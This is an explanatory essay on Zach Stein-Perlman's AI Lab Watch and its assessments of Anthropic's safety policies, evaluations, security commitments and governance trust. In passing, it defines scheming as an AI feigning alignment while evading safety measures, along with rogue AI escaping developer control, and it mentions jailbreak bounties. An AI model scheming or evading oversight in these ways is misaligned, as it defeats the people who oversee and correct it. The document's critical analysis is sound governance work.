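# AI Lab Watch and Zach Stein-Perlman's Public Scrutiny of Anthropic

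## AI Lab Watch, its author and the company it examined

AI Lab Watch was a website on which Zach Stein-Perlman, a writer on AI governance, tracked what the largest AI companies were doing about extreme risks and said what he thought they should do. He used "extreme risks" to mean catastrophes on the scale of human extinction, especially those in which people lose control of powerful AI systems. He launched the site on 30 April 2024 and stopped maintaining it in September 2025. It had a scorecard that graded the companies, some resource pages, and a blog that also went out as a newsletter. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was one of the companies he graded. Critics charge that the AI safety community (the researchers, funders, forum writers and advocates who work on catastrophic risk from AI) takes Anthropic's word when it should check for itself.

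### Anthropic and its promises

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public good that its directors must balance against stockholders' financial interests. Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors. Stein-Perlman suspected that stockholders could override the trust.

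The company's main safety document is its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first published in September 2023, which ties safeguards to how dangerous its models' capabilities are. The safeguards come in numbered tiers called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter requirements at higher numbers. ASL-3, for instance, requires tighter security and stronger protection against misuse than ASL-2. To find out which tier a model needs, Anthropic runs dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether the model could help cause severe harm, for example by guiding a novice through making a pathogen or by breaking into a defended computer network.

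These tests happen at intervals, and models keep improving in between. In *Zach Stein-Perlman's Shortform*, his thread of short posts on the forum LessWrong, Stein-Perlman pointed out that the RSP therefore relied on a "safety buffer" and did not require Anthropic to test the final version of a model. The buffer is meant to set the threshold low enough that a model that passes one round of tests cannot become dangerous before the next. Whether this works depends on how good the tests are and how candidly Anthropic interprets the results, and outsiders can judge both only from what the company publishes.

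### The author and the launch

Stein-Perlman collected company documents for about a year before he had a site for them. In 2023 he posted reading lists on AI policy and on ideas for AI labs, a compilation of the labs' statements on governance, and notices of new safety policies, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's. He posted on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two sites where much of the AI safety community argues in public. In one LessWrong comment he said he was socially close to Redwood Research, METR and ARC, all nonprofits that work on AI safety. He did not work at Anthropic, though at least one LessWrong reader had mistaken him for someone who did.

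When he launched the project, Stein-Perlman (2024) described it in *Introducing AI Lab Watch* as "unincorporated, unfunded, not affiliated with any orgs/people" and said it was just him. Michael Keenan had done most of the web development, and friends had given advice. Stein-Perlman asked for better criteria, corrections, collaborators and an institution willing to house the project.

It also left readers unsure of the site's purpose. One assumed the site was meant to pressure the companies, which would require public attention. Stein-Perlman replied that getting attention had been part of the original goal, but that he had realised some weeks earlier that he was not on track to get it, and had launched mostly to find out whether to continue and with what aims. He thought a scorecard for the public would need criteria less focused on existential risk, the backing of a credible organisation,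 and scoring by recognised experts. He expected someone else to make one soon. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), a report card from an established nonprofit with an independent review panel, closely fits that description. AI Lab Watch remained a smaller project, a reference work used mainly by people who already cared about the subject.

### How he worked

Stein-Perlman listed actions that a company could take to reduce extreme risk, looked for public evidence that each company was taking them, and published what he found, including the gaps. He explained on the home page that he grouped the criteria into categories and weighted them, that the scores and weights were "largely judgment calls", and that he endorsed the words more than the numbers.

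Grading companies on public evidence will underrate a company that does good work quietly, and may overrate one that publishes a good plan and neglects it, at least until someone notices. Within two days of the launch, a commenter who posted as Dan H objected that Google surely had better information security than OpenAI or Anthropic, since it had far more experience protecting valuable assets. Stein-Perlman agreed, but he could not find objective, publicly checkable criteria that would capture what Google did well, and he asked for suggestions.

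He also tended to read promises literally. The same commenter thought OpenAI deserved credit for pledging 20% of its computing power to the problem of controlling superintelligent AI. Stein-Perlman replied that the pledge covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years. Since the company's total was growing exponentially, the amount promised might look quite small by 2027. He added that a real commitment of even 5% would be nice.

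### The post on external evaluators

*AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* (Stein-Perlman, 2024), a post from the site's first month, shows the method best. It concerned METR (formerly ARC Evals), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Stein-Perlman wrote that METR had tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 before release in the first half of 2023, but seemed to have had no special access since. This contradicted the belief of many people in AI safety that METR had continuing relationships with the big companies and got to examine their models before release.

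The word "seemed" matters here because he was arguing from an absence of public evidence, and companies can share models privately. But he had stronger evidence from METR itself. On its home page, METR described its earlier work with Anthropic and OpenAI as a pilot of informal procedures. It said that evaluators ought to have formal arrangements and guaranteed access, and added, "We do not yet have such arrangements."

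Stein-Perlman wrote that Google DeepMind had shared two Gemini models with outside groups, apparently including the UK government's AI Safety Institute, but it shared only versions that already had safety training and did not let the testers retrain them. OpenAI had said in February 2023 that independent audits before release were important and that it would say more later that year. As far as he could tell, it never did, beyond mentioning that it had shared GPT-4 with METR. He recorded no current arrangement at Anthropic either. Its RSP mentioned external audits only among early thoughts about ASL-4, a tier the company had not yet defined.

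Stein-Perlman gave two reasons why outside testers need more access to a model than ordinary users get. First, if testers can switch off the model's safety filters and retrain it, and still cannot get it to do anything dangerous, that is much stronger evidence that ordinary users will also fail than if the filters had blocked the testers. Second, someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, can remove its safety training, so testing the protected version reveals little about the danger from theft.

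He also distinguished evaluation from red-teaming, which the companies had promised the White House they would do. The two are easy to confuse. In red-teaming, as he described it, a few experts in a dangerous field each spend perhaps ten hours trying to get a model to behave badly, using any method they can think of. An evaluation organisation uses a standardised set of tests that it may have spent 10,000 hours developing. Both are useful, but even extensive red-teaming does not count as an evaluation.

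In *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, Stein-Perlman criticised DeepMind but overlooked its account of the external testing of Gemini 1.5 Pro, in which outside groups had several weeks with the model and could turn its safety filters down or off. He apologised in the LessWrong comments, wrote "Yay DeepMind!" and promised to edit the post. In the published version, he credits Mary Phuong with pointing out the mistake.

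The same comments partly explained something that had puzzled him about Anthropic. The company had said that working with METR took significant scientific and engineering support on its side, but not why. A commenter who evidently knew the collaboration at first hand wrote that Anthropic had been overhauling its systems at the time, which made it painful to keep a model running for the testers, and that both organisations kept changing their points of contact. The commenter added that once the set-up exists, sharing a model amounts to clicking a button. Stein-Perlman thought this sounded like an unusual difficulty and hoped it was the full explanation, because some of Anthropic's statements had suggested that sharing models was hard in general. He added that those statements perhaps referred to deep access or intensive support, but then they did not explain why the companies failed to offer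 more basic access. Another reader passed on a blunter explanation from an employee of one of the companies, who said that outside evaluators are slow and that the company is far better at drawing out its own models' capabilities.

The post's description of METR's position is now out of date. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google let METR examine their strongest in-house models and shared unpublished details of how they use and monitor them, according to *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*. That goes further in one respect than what Stein-Perlman had asked for in 2024, since his post dealt mainly with models on their way to release. Nothing suggests that the post caused the change, but it does seem to have been accurate in May 2024 on a point that much of his own community had misunderstood.

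### Other companies

Stein-Perlman did not single out Anthropic for criticism, and he often used harsher language about other companies. In May 2024, a day after posting the news of DeepMind's new Frontier Safety Framework, he called it "weak and unambitious" in the title of a second post. In a September 2025 issue of the *AI Lab Watch* newsletter, he called xAI's framework "dreadful" and noted that xAI had not replied. In another issue, from the summer of 2025, he wrote that all the companies' published plans for protecting their most powerful models from theft were very inadequate.

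He criticised OpenAI most persistently. OpenAI had promised in its safety policy to publish a scorecard of each model's risk level by category, but when it released GPT-4o in May 2024, it said only that no category scored above "medium". Stein-Perlman kept pointing this out until the company published the scorecard and the test results, when he said "yay OpenAI" and dropped the matter. He also followed the news that OpenAI had threatened to take away departing employees' equity unless they signed non-disparagement agreements, which barred them from criticising the company. He first treated a whistleblowers' complaint against OpenAI as evidence of a new kind of misconduct, but marked his post "probably exaggerated" after a commenter rebutted the legal claims.

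The last issue of the newsletter, *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025), compared the companies' positions on regulation. Stein-Perlman called OpenAI's letter against SB 53, a light California bill on AI safety, "wrong/deceitful". Anthropic supported that bill, and he judged its policy recommendations better for safety than its competitors'. But he also wrote that Anthropic basically opposed any regulation beyond transparency, and that many people overestimated the support it expressed in its 2024 letter on SB 1047, an earlier and stronger California bill. Anthropic wrote in that letter that the bill's benefits "likely" outweighed its costs, but that it was not certain of this.

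In 2024 Stein-Perlman wrote that he considered Anthropic the best of the leading companies on safety, in a note at the top of a list of things he wanted it to do. He said he had written the list for Anthropic because it was the most likely to listen to him, and that a list for any other company would contain most of the same requests and many more. He soon decided that publishing it had been a poor use of everyone's attention.

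### The second scorecard and the end of the site

In May 2025 he replaced the scorecard with a new version, having redone the content from scratch. Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, designed the new pages so that readers could click on any company or category to see the underlying evidence. The new version (Stein-Perlman, 2025) covered seven companies: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and DeepSeek. In his LessWrong announcement, *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he admitted that he did not feel great about the numbers and mostly saw the scorecard as a collection of information. When a reader asked why the page then had so many numbers, he replied that they were much better than nothing and that he knew of no better design.

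By then his interest was shifting from what companies promised to what their test results could support. AI Lab Watch's *I made a new safety scorecard*, the newsletter version of the announcement, introduced a second site, AI Safety Claims Analysis, about the companies' dangerous-capability evaluations. As far as he knew, almost nobody else was analysing them. He planned to extend the site to safeguards, because one company had just begun to base its safety case on them instead of on a claim that its model was harmless.

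Four months later, in September 2025, he stopped maintaining the website. A notice on the home page said that he might return to it or hand it to someone else, but gave no reason. His later profiles suggest a change of subject more than a disagreement with his earlier work. On LessWrong, Stein-Perlman describes his work as "Prioritization research for longtermist philanthropy", meaning research into where donors who care most about the long-run future should give. In October 2025 he shared another writer's post, *Considerations around career costs of political donations* (2025), and argued in a note that for almost everyone the direct effects of a large political donation strongly outweigh the personal side effects. In December he posted an introduction to the tax treatment of year-end gifts.

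## How Anthropic was scored and its safety claims checked

An early commenter on AI Lab Watch worried that readers would confuse being safer than rivals with being safe enough, and pointed out that the top-ranked lab could still cause a catastrophe. The scorecards mostly show how Anthropic compares with Google DeepMind or OpenAI. Stein-Perlman comes closer to assessing whether Anthropic is safe enough in his posts about particular safety claims, and the company looks worse in them.

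### The 2024 scorecard and its critics

The first scorecard had headings such as deployment, training, security and internal governance. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and posts on LessWrong as Dan H, objected to nearly every heading. He thought the site was presented as covering extreme risks but was about rogue AI, meaning systems that escape their developers' control, and that it gave too little weight to biological weapons. He wanted its focus on rogue AI stated up front. He said a scorecard about rogue AI should put perhaps half its weight on precautions during training, since that is when such a system might escape.

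He also thought it counted some things more than once. Under "training", a company earned twice as many points for having someone work on scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI on tasks too hard for people to check) as for red-teaming. Much the same work earned credit again under two other headings about alignment. The governance section gave a fifth of its points for not using non-disparagement agreements and none for having a chief risk officer.

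Hendrycks's last big complaint was that voluntary promises earned too many points, because companies can easily break them. This is a good objection, but it is in tension with his surprise, in the same comment, that Microsoft got 1% for risk assessment when it had signed the White House's 2023 voluntary commitments. Those commitments include testing for dangerous capabilities, but they are also only promises. Stein-Perlman later told a reporter for Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* (2024) that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could replicate themselves, a test named in the commitments. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking, which could be a precursor to self-replication.

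Stein-Perlman replied briefly to Hendrycks. He thanked him, said he had some factual disagreements that he might add later, and offered to write a full defence if readers thought the comment showed the project was full of mistakes. He conceded more to another commenter, who had noticed that the deployment criteria would mark down a company for releasing a model's weights even after a careful and reasonable risk assessment. Stein-Perlman agreed this was a flaw and found text on his own site that contradicted the principle he had meant to apply.

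### The 2025 scorecard

The second version still emphasized loss of control, but did so explicitly. It had a category for scheming, in which an AI system pretends to share its developers' aims while working to gain power or evade safety measures, and weighted it almost twice as heavily as preventing misuse. Safety research now had a single category. The table shows the scores AI Lab Watch gave the top three companies on 13 July 2025, and its last column multiplies each of Anthropic's scores by its weight.

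| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Points for Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% | 11.9 |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 0.6 |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 9.5 |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 1.4 |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0.4 |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% | 2.8 |
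| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0.8 |
| Overall | 100% | 27% | 21% | 17% | 27.5 |

About 21 of Anthropic's 27.5 points come from risk assessment and safety research. Anthropic led because it tested its models for dangerous capabilities, published research and helped outside researchers. DeepMind scored higher on scheming, extreme security and planning, but both companies' scores on the first two are so low that the difference hardly matters. Stein-Perlman judged that both had done almost nothing to prepare for a scheming model or to protect their model weights from the world's most capable hacking organisations.

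The ranking does not depend much on the weights. If all seven categories count equally, Anthropic gets 25.6%, DeepMind 20.1% and OpenAI 15.4%. DeepMind would catch up with Anthropic if scheming made up about 65% of the total, or planning about 39%, with the other weights shrinking in proportion. Someone who thinks scheming is nearly the whole problem could choose the first weighting. But the scores within each category are also judgment calls, and changing the weights can't correct them.

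Anders Lindström, a reader who thought it silly to put percentages on guesswork, asked under *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* what 27% meant. Nobody seems to have answered. Stein-Perlman had already told Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic employee who questioned the numbers, that they conveyed a lot of real information. Oliver Habryka, who had helped with the design, defended them more modestly, saying they show readers where to look, usually where scores vary most or are unusually low or high.

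Anthropic's 27% score is a weighted share of the actions on Stein-Perlman's list, not the probability that Anthropic is safe. He said the list left out important things that are hard to measure, and he set the weights partly by how much the public evidence could reveal.

He trusted his broad comparisons even less when it came to honesty. He had planned an overall comparison for a page on "integrity incidents", cases in which companies had misled people or broken promises. He explained under AI Lab Watch's *New page integrity* that he gave up because he had "little confidence in my high-level judgments on the topic". He also warned against counting incidents, because OpenAI and Anthropic make more public commitments, which is good but gives them more to break. He knew of no such incident at xAI, because xAI never talked about safety.

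The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), published the same month as the July scorecard, also ranked Anthropic first, with a C+. It put OpenAI second and DeepMind third, while Stein-Perlman had DeepMind ahead of OpenAI. The institute's index also covers present-day harms and corporate governance, and OpenAI scored higher than DeepMind on governance. On existential safety, the category closest to Stein-Perlman's concerns, Anthropic got a D, DeepMind a D- and OpenAI an F, which matches his order. In the institute's December *AI Safety Index Report* (2025), all three companies got a D on existential safety, and Anthropic still ranked first overall with a C+.

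### Do the test results show that the models are safe?

By June 2025, AI companies were publishing the results of dangerous-capability evaluations and concluding that their models were not too dangerous. That month, in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman argued that the companies mostly failed to explain how the results supported this conclusion, especially for biological weapons and hacking, where the models' results often looked strong. He made this criticism of OpenAI and DeepMind as well as Anthropic.

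His main Anthropic example was Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which were released together. Anthropic said that Opus 4 might have dangerous biological capabilities and therefore needed strong safeguards, but that the smaller Sonnet 4 was below the threshold. It gave many test results and mentioned thresholds for many of the tests, but mostly did not say what the thresholds meant or which tests it based its decision on. He called at least two of the thresholds absurd. Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, as Anthropic repeatedly pointed out, but a weaker model can still be dangerous.

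The hacking results were even harder to interpret. Anthropic had named two groups of tests as its key indicators of catastrophic risk. For the first, it reported that Opus 4 solved the only easy challenge and one of three medium ones. The second was a set of three simulated networks, and Anthropic said only that Opus 4 did generally better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on all three. Sonnet 3.7 had already passed two of them, so Opus 4 must have done very well, yet Anthropic said it had ruled out dangerous capabilities.

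Stein-Perlman's other complaint was about elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. If testers give a model poor tools or let it quit early, they will underestimate what a determined user could do with it. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 from its successor, Sonnet 3.7. METR had earlier got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6 on the same part. The gap between the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was about ten times the gap between the two models in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic had noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman assumed that this was because Anthropic's elicitation was worse, and said that there might be a fine reason but that Anthropic should explain it.

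A low score of this kind could affect a decision. Anthropic said in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) that it could rule out its two thresholds for automated AI research by showing that a model could not yet do a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours. In *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, Stein-Perlman disputed Anthropic's claim to have shown this for Sonnet 3.7, because the company seemed to have substantially under-elicited the model on at least one test and probably on others.

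One commenter on *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* was less worried, calling Anthropic's high thresholds reasonably defensible and arguing that models do much better on tests than at real work, but wanted Anthropic to explain its reasoning more clearly. Stein-Perlman himself wrote that he didn't expect evaluation results to change companies' safeguards or release decisions much in practice. Opus 4 looks like a counterexample, since Anthropic had just put it under stricter safeguards after failing to rule out dangerous capabilities.

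Anthropic has conceded much of Stein-Perlman's case, though not in response to him. Its log of changes to the RSP (Anthropic, 2026) still includes an October 2024 admission that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step, but Anthropic thought the risk of substantial underestimation was low. In July 2025, one of the institute's reviewers made Stein-Perlman's other point in very similar terms, writing that the reasoning linking a test to the risk "is usually absent".

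### The safeguards and a late change to the standard

By August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and xAI were all saying that their best models might help extremists make biological weapons, so they had to show that the models were safe despite this. Stein-Perlman examined their safety claims in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025) and gave Anthropic more credit than the other companies for its protection against misuse. Anthropic had published a reasonable outline of its defences, which rely on classifiers (separate models that detect and block dangerous answers), and decent evidence that they were hard to get around. He didn't think this amounted to a full safety case.

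Stein-Perlman was more critical of the defences against theft. Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard requires it to be highly protected against non-state attackers who try to steal model weights. On 14 May 2025 the company narrowed the standard to exclude "sophisticated insiders", meaning anyone who has, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. It announced ASL-3 protections for Opus 4 eight days later. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objected within a day or so, and Stein-Perlman raised the same point in August. He argued that the exclusion probably covers many employees and that outside hackers can often get in by compromising an employee, so a company that can't stop insiders may be unable to stop criminal gangs either. He presumed that Anthropic had changed the standard because it couldn't meet the old one.

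Anthropic called the change "a minor revision" to a footnote and said the earlier text had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. According to Greenblatt, Anthropic justified the change by saying that theft adds little to the risk of amateurs making weapons with a model at this level. He replied that the same standard has to protect every later model until the company reaches the next tier, and that some of those models would be far more worth stealing. When the argument resumed on LessWrong, this time over staff at partner companies, someone at Anthropic wrote that the company seemed to them to meet the standard in letter and spirit, but that it wasn't their call.

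People outside Anthropic cannot settle this, because the company has not said how many people the exclusion covers. Stein-Perlman's explanation is a natural guess. The timing looks bad, but Greenblatt allowed that Anthropic might have complied throughout, for example with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep up.

Both men thought other companies' security commitments were worse than Anthropic's. Anthropic was the only company that said it wanted to protect future models from theft by states, but Stein-Perlman found no real plan for doing so and thought the statement was little better than "trust us". He expected companies to abandon their plans for strong security when the cost became clear.

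### Promises and the bug bounty

Stein-Perlman also kept a list of the companies' commitments. When he announced it on AI Lab Watch, he said it was not connected to the scorecard. He thought companies should announce good practices and then show that they were following them. He also thought that if a measure would be costly and useless for one company to take alone, the company should promise to take it if assured that all its main competitors would too.

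Anthropic's bug bounty pledge shows that even a simple commitment can be hard to check. In July 2023 Anthropic and six other companies agreed with the White House to reward outsiders who find flaws in their systems, and the White House said the companies had chosen to act on the commitments immediately. A LessWrong comment on the first RSP, published that September, said Anthropic had no bounty programme. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* reported a new programme on 8 August 2024, more than a year after the pledge.

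Anthropic's own account makes the delay less clear. In *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, Anthropic said it had already been running an invitation-only programme for model safety, but did not say when it had started. If that programme began promptly, Anthropic kept its word, but nobody outside the company could see that. The new programme was also invitation-only at first. It paid up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably gets a model past its safeguards across many harmful subjects.

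Anthropic was slow to show that it had kept the pledge, but its bounty was still better than its competitors' because it covered jailbreaks. Transformer reported that the bounties at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded them, and Stein-Perlman observed that the pledge was so vague that such programmes arguably complied.

### What became of the Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic had changed larger promises before 2026. In 2023 it said it would define the capability thresholds for ASL-4, and the tests to give early warning of them, before training ASL-3 models. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, from May 2025, reported that the policy by then had thresholds but not the detailed tests. A spokesperson rejected the suggestion that Anthropic could change the policy at any time and said the company had a defined process for updates.

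Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, went much further. Since 2023, the RSP had publicly committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic (2026) replaced that commitment with a list of measures it plans to take whatever others do and a more ambitious list it recommends for the whole industry. A new Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals that Anthropic describes as nonbinding and will grade itself on.

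Anthropic said the old policy had pushed it to build better safeguards and had encouraged other companies to adopt similar frameworks. But the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not good enough to show that the risk was high either. Stein-Perlman had made a similar point eight months earlier. Anthropic also said governments had been slow to act, and that no company might be able to meet the strictest requirements alone. It cited a RAND report that calls security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

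*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, describes another of the company's justifications, which is that the old policy created perverse incentives. Crossing a threshold brought burdensome obligations, so Anthropic had a reason to find that a model had not crossed it. If that is right, Stein-Perlman was right to press for the reasoning behind the finding on Sonnet 4.

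His prediction about security also held up, though the explanation can't have entirely surprised him. In August 2025 he had written that even a safety-focused company shouldn't adopt the highest level of security alone, partly because less careful companies would rush ahead. He wanted a company in that position to say loudly that the situation was bad and try to coordinate with the others. Version 3.0 does some of this by requiring Anthropic to publish Risk Reports every three to six months. The reports must explain how a model's capabilities, the threats and the safeguards fit together, and discuss any gap between Anthropic's own measures and those it recommends for the industry.

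Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had simply broken its word. He thought that walking back a promise does harm even when the promise was not a hard commitment and the reasons are strong. The person who led the policy's rewrite defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, saying that some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work, but accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. One commenter replied that it was more than an impression, because Anthropic employees had said in almost every conversation that the RSP was an explicit commitment and that people should hold the company to it.

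Under the new arrangements, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examined part of the first Risk Report and found that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. But outside review was not yet compulsory for Anthropic's models when version 3.0 of the policy came out. Version 3.1, in April, made it clearer that the company remains free to pause when the policy doesn't require it, but didn't commit the company to doing so.

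In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* praised Anthropic's transparency and comparatively detailed framework, and recommended that it "Reverse the RSP 3.0 walk-back on pause commitments". According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Anthropic again ranked first with a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. Anthropic's overall grade had also been C+ in both 2025 editions, before it gave up the pause commitment.

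## Whether the Long-Term Benefit Trust can act against stockholders

Anthropic was free to rewrite its own RSP, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust ought to be harder to undo because it rests on voting stock and legal agreements. Stein-Perlman wanted to know whether the trustees could do anything that stockholders seriously disliked. For more than two years, outsiders could only infer the answer from incomplete information.

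### How the Trust works

In an ordinary corporation, only stockholders can elect, remove or sue the directors, so directors have good reason to put stockholders' financial interests first. Directors of a public benefit corporation may weigh other interests too, but Anthropic pointed out when it announced the Trust in 2023 that this freedom does not make them answerable to anyone else. Anthropic created the Trust to add that accountability. The Trust holds Class T shares, which have almost no financial value but let it elect and remove some of the directors.

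Morley, Berger and Simmerman helped design the trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers. Their account, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, explains that the trustees would at first elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic said the trustees would be able to elect a majority within four years in any case.

The trustees also get advance notice of certain major actions, and they can ask the company for information, though it may withhold some. Neither account mentions a veto. Trustees who dislike a decision have to work through the directors they elect. Anthropic did not expect the trustees to interfere in ordinary business. Its example of their role was making sure leaders have reasons to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks and don't put being first to market above everything else.

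Because the structure was an experiment, Anthropic included ways to change it. The trustees and the stockholders can agree on a change. The trustees and the directors could also agree on one, but only until the Trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the Trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic calls this a "failsafe" and said the required supermajority would rise as the Trust gained power. Neither Anthropic nor its lawyers said how large that supermajority was.

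These rules determine what the trustees may legally do, but a decision might not last once angry stockholders responded to it. Outsiders might never find out whether it would, because trustees who expect to lose a fight with stockholders over a decision have a reason not to make it.

### The argument that the Trust might be powerless

Stein-Perlman (2024) argued in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that if stockholders can use the failsafe to change or abolish the Trust, its independence depends on how many of them must agree. A "supermajority" could mean almost anything above half. He thought a few investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might control a large fraction of the shares, in which case people who mainly wanted profits could easily reach the threshold. Even without a vote, the threat of one could be enough to make the trustees comply.

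Stein-Perlman was also worried by the lawyers' statement that the company, and groups of stockholders that had held a large enough stake for long enough, could "enforce" the Trust. He wrote that he did not know what this meant, but that it sounded like another way to control the trustees.

Stein-Perlman inferred the rest of his case from Anthropic's silence. The company had not published the Trust Agreement, which sets out the trustees' powers and who can change them. It also had not said whether the Trust had elected a director in autumn 2023, as Vox had reported it would. Stein-Perlman could hardly imagine how publishing a few percentages would hurt Anthropic, unless the percentages were weak and would make the company look bad.

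Stein-Perlman objected to the secrecy, but he did not claim that the Trust should have as much power as possible. He allowed that other groups perhaps ought to be able to step in if the Trust collapsed or did something illegitimate, or simply to reassure investors.

### Replies to the argument

The word "powerless" drew the most objections. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum who agreed with much of the post argued that a constrained power is still a power. They would call the Trust powerless only if investors could trivially stop it from overriding their financial interests, for instance by a simple majority vote, and they put the chance of that below 5%. Another commenter thought the chance that the Trust was powerless was probably above 10%, and was open to betting on it. Stein-Perlman replied that the public information was very consistent with investors holding "an axe over the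 Trust", and that "maybe powerless" was a fair description.

The test case was OpenAI, whose board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that Altman was back four days later, after an employee revolt and huge pressure from investors, and that most of the directors responsible for the firing were on their way out. The first commenter thought the firing could have worked in slightly different circumstances, because prediction markets had often put the chance of Altman's quick return well below 50%. Another commenter replied that those odds reflected only how little the traders knew, and that the board may have been bound to lose for reasons the traders couldn't see, such as the strength of OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft.

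The objection to the word "powerless" seems right, since Anthropic had already said that overriding the trustees took more than a simple majority, which gave them some power. But OpenAI's experience supports the underlying worry and suggests that the voting threshold is only part of it, because Altman's supporters defeated the board without having to amend a charter. Stein-Perlman made a similar point in the LessWrong comments on *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, and credited it partly to the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. He said that a trust that has to resist people with enormous incentives could easily fail in practice, even if its drafters meant well. His post made the narrower claim that the trust's text might turn out to be obviously weak.

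Another reader suggested that the terms might be strong, and that Anthropic might be keeping them secret for fear of looking unpredictable to investors and business partners after the chaos at OpenAI. Stein-Perlman answered that Anthropic sometimes boasted of the Trust's independence, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had talked about some investors disliking it. The big investors presumably knew the terms anyway. This makes the reader's explanation less likely, but it doesn't establish Stein-Perlman's, because companies also keep contracts private out of habit. After the post, Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic told Stein-Perlman that he expected the company to publish more about its governance.

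The worry about enforcement turned out to be the weakest part of the case. In an ordinary trust, the beneficiaries can go to court if the trustees misbehave. Anthropic's is a "purpose trust", which has no beneficiaries, so someone else needs the right to enforce it. One commenter guessed that the enforcement clause lets the company and long-term stockholders hold the trustees to the Trust's stated purpose, but was not sure whether they could also dissolve it. Someone independent later told Stein-Perlman that the clause was normal under Delaware law and mattered only if the trustees broke the rules. He welcomed this, though he had not verified it and was still a little suspicious. He did not discuss one drawback, which is that everyone the clause names has a financial interest in Anthropic. If the trustees were too timid, the public would have to rely on the company or its stockholders to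 complain.

### The thresholds in the certificate

In June 2024 Stein-Perlman obtained Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, its founding charter, from the state of Delaware, which sells copies to anyone. The percentages he had wanted Anthropic to share were therefore already available to the public, although the company's announcement had not mentioned them.

The certificate gave stockholders two ways to approve a change to the Trust. They could meet a single threshold counted across nearly all the voting stock, excluding the Trust's shares, or win separate votes among the founders and groups of preferred stockholders from particular funding rounds. Both routes became harder in November 2025, a year after the Trust's right to elect a majority of the board fully phased in.

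| Period | Single vote | Separate votes | Votes needed to block the single vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before November 2025 | 75% of voting power | Majorities of the founders' shares and of preferred shares | Just over 25% |
| From November 2025 | 85% of voting power | 75% of the founders' shares, 50% of Series A preferred and 75% of other voting preferred | Just over 15% |

These thresholds are high, so it would be odd if Anthropic withheld them because they looked weak. A change to the certificate that affected the Trust also needed approval from 75% of the board. On a five-member board that means four directors, so once the Trust had elected three, any two of those three could block the change.

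Stein-Perlman thought this would protect the Trust well against changes to the certificate, but concluded that all his concerns still applied in some form. The Trust Agreement was not public and might contain other ways to disempower the trustees, and he did not know who held the voting shares. He counted the lack of anything alarming slightly in the Trust's favour, but warned that he was not qualified to spot a well-hidden loophole.

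One passage puzzled Stein-Perlman because it seemed to protect the Trust too much. As he read it, the Class T stock would exist until the Trust agreed to convert it, and nobody could strip it of its powers before then. He assumed he had misunderstood. But *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong post about the September 2026 certificate, came to much the same conclusion. The post reported finding nothing in that certificate that would let other stockholders override the Trust, and argued that any such mechanism must be in the Trust Agreement. Morley and colleagues had written that all the main documents used the same amendment process, so the thresholds in the earlier certificates probably applied to the agreement as well, though nobody could confirm this without seeing it.

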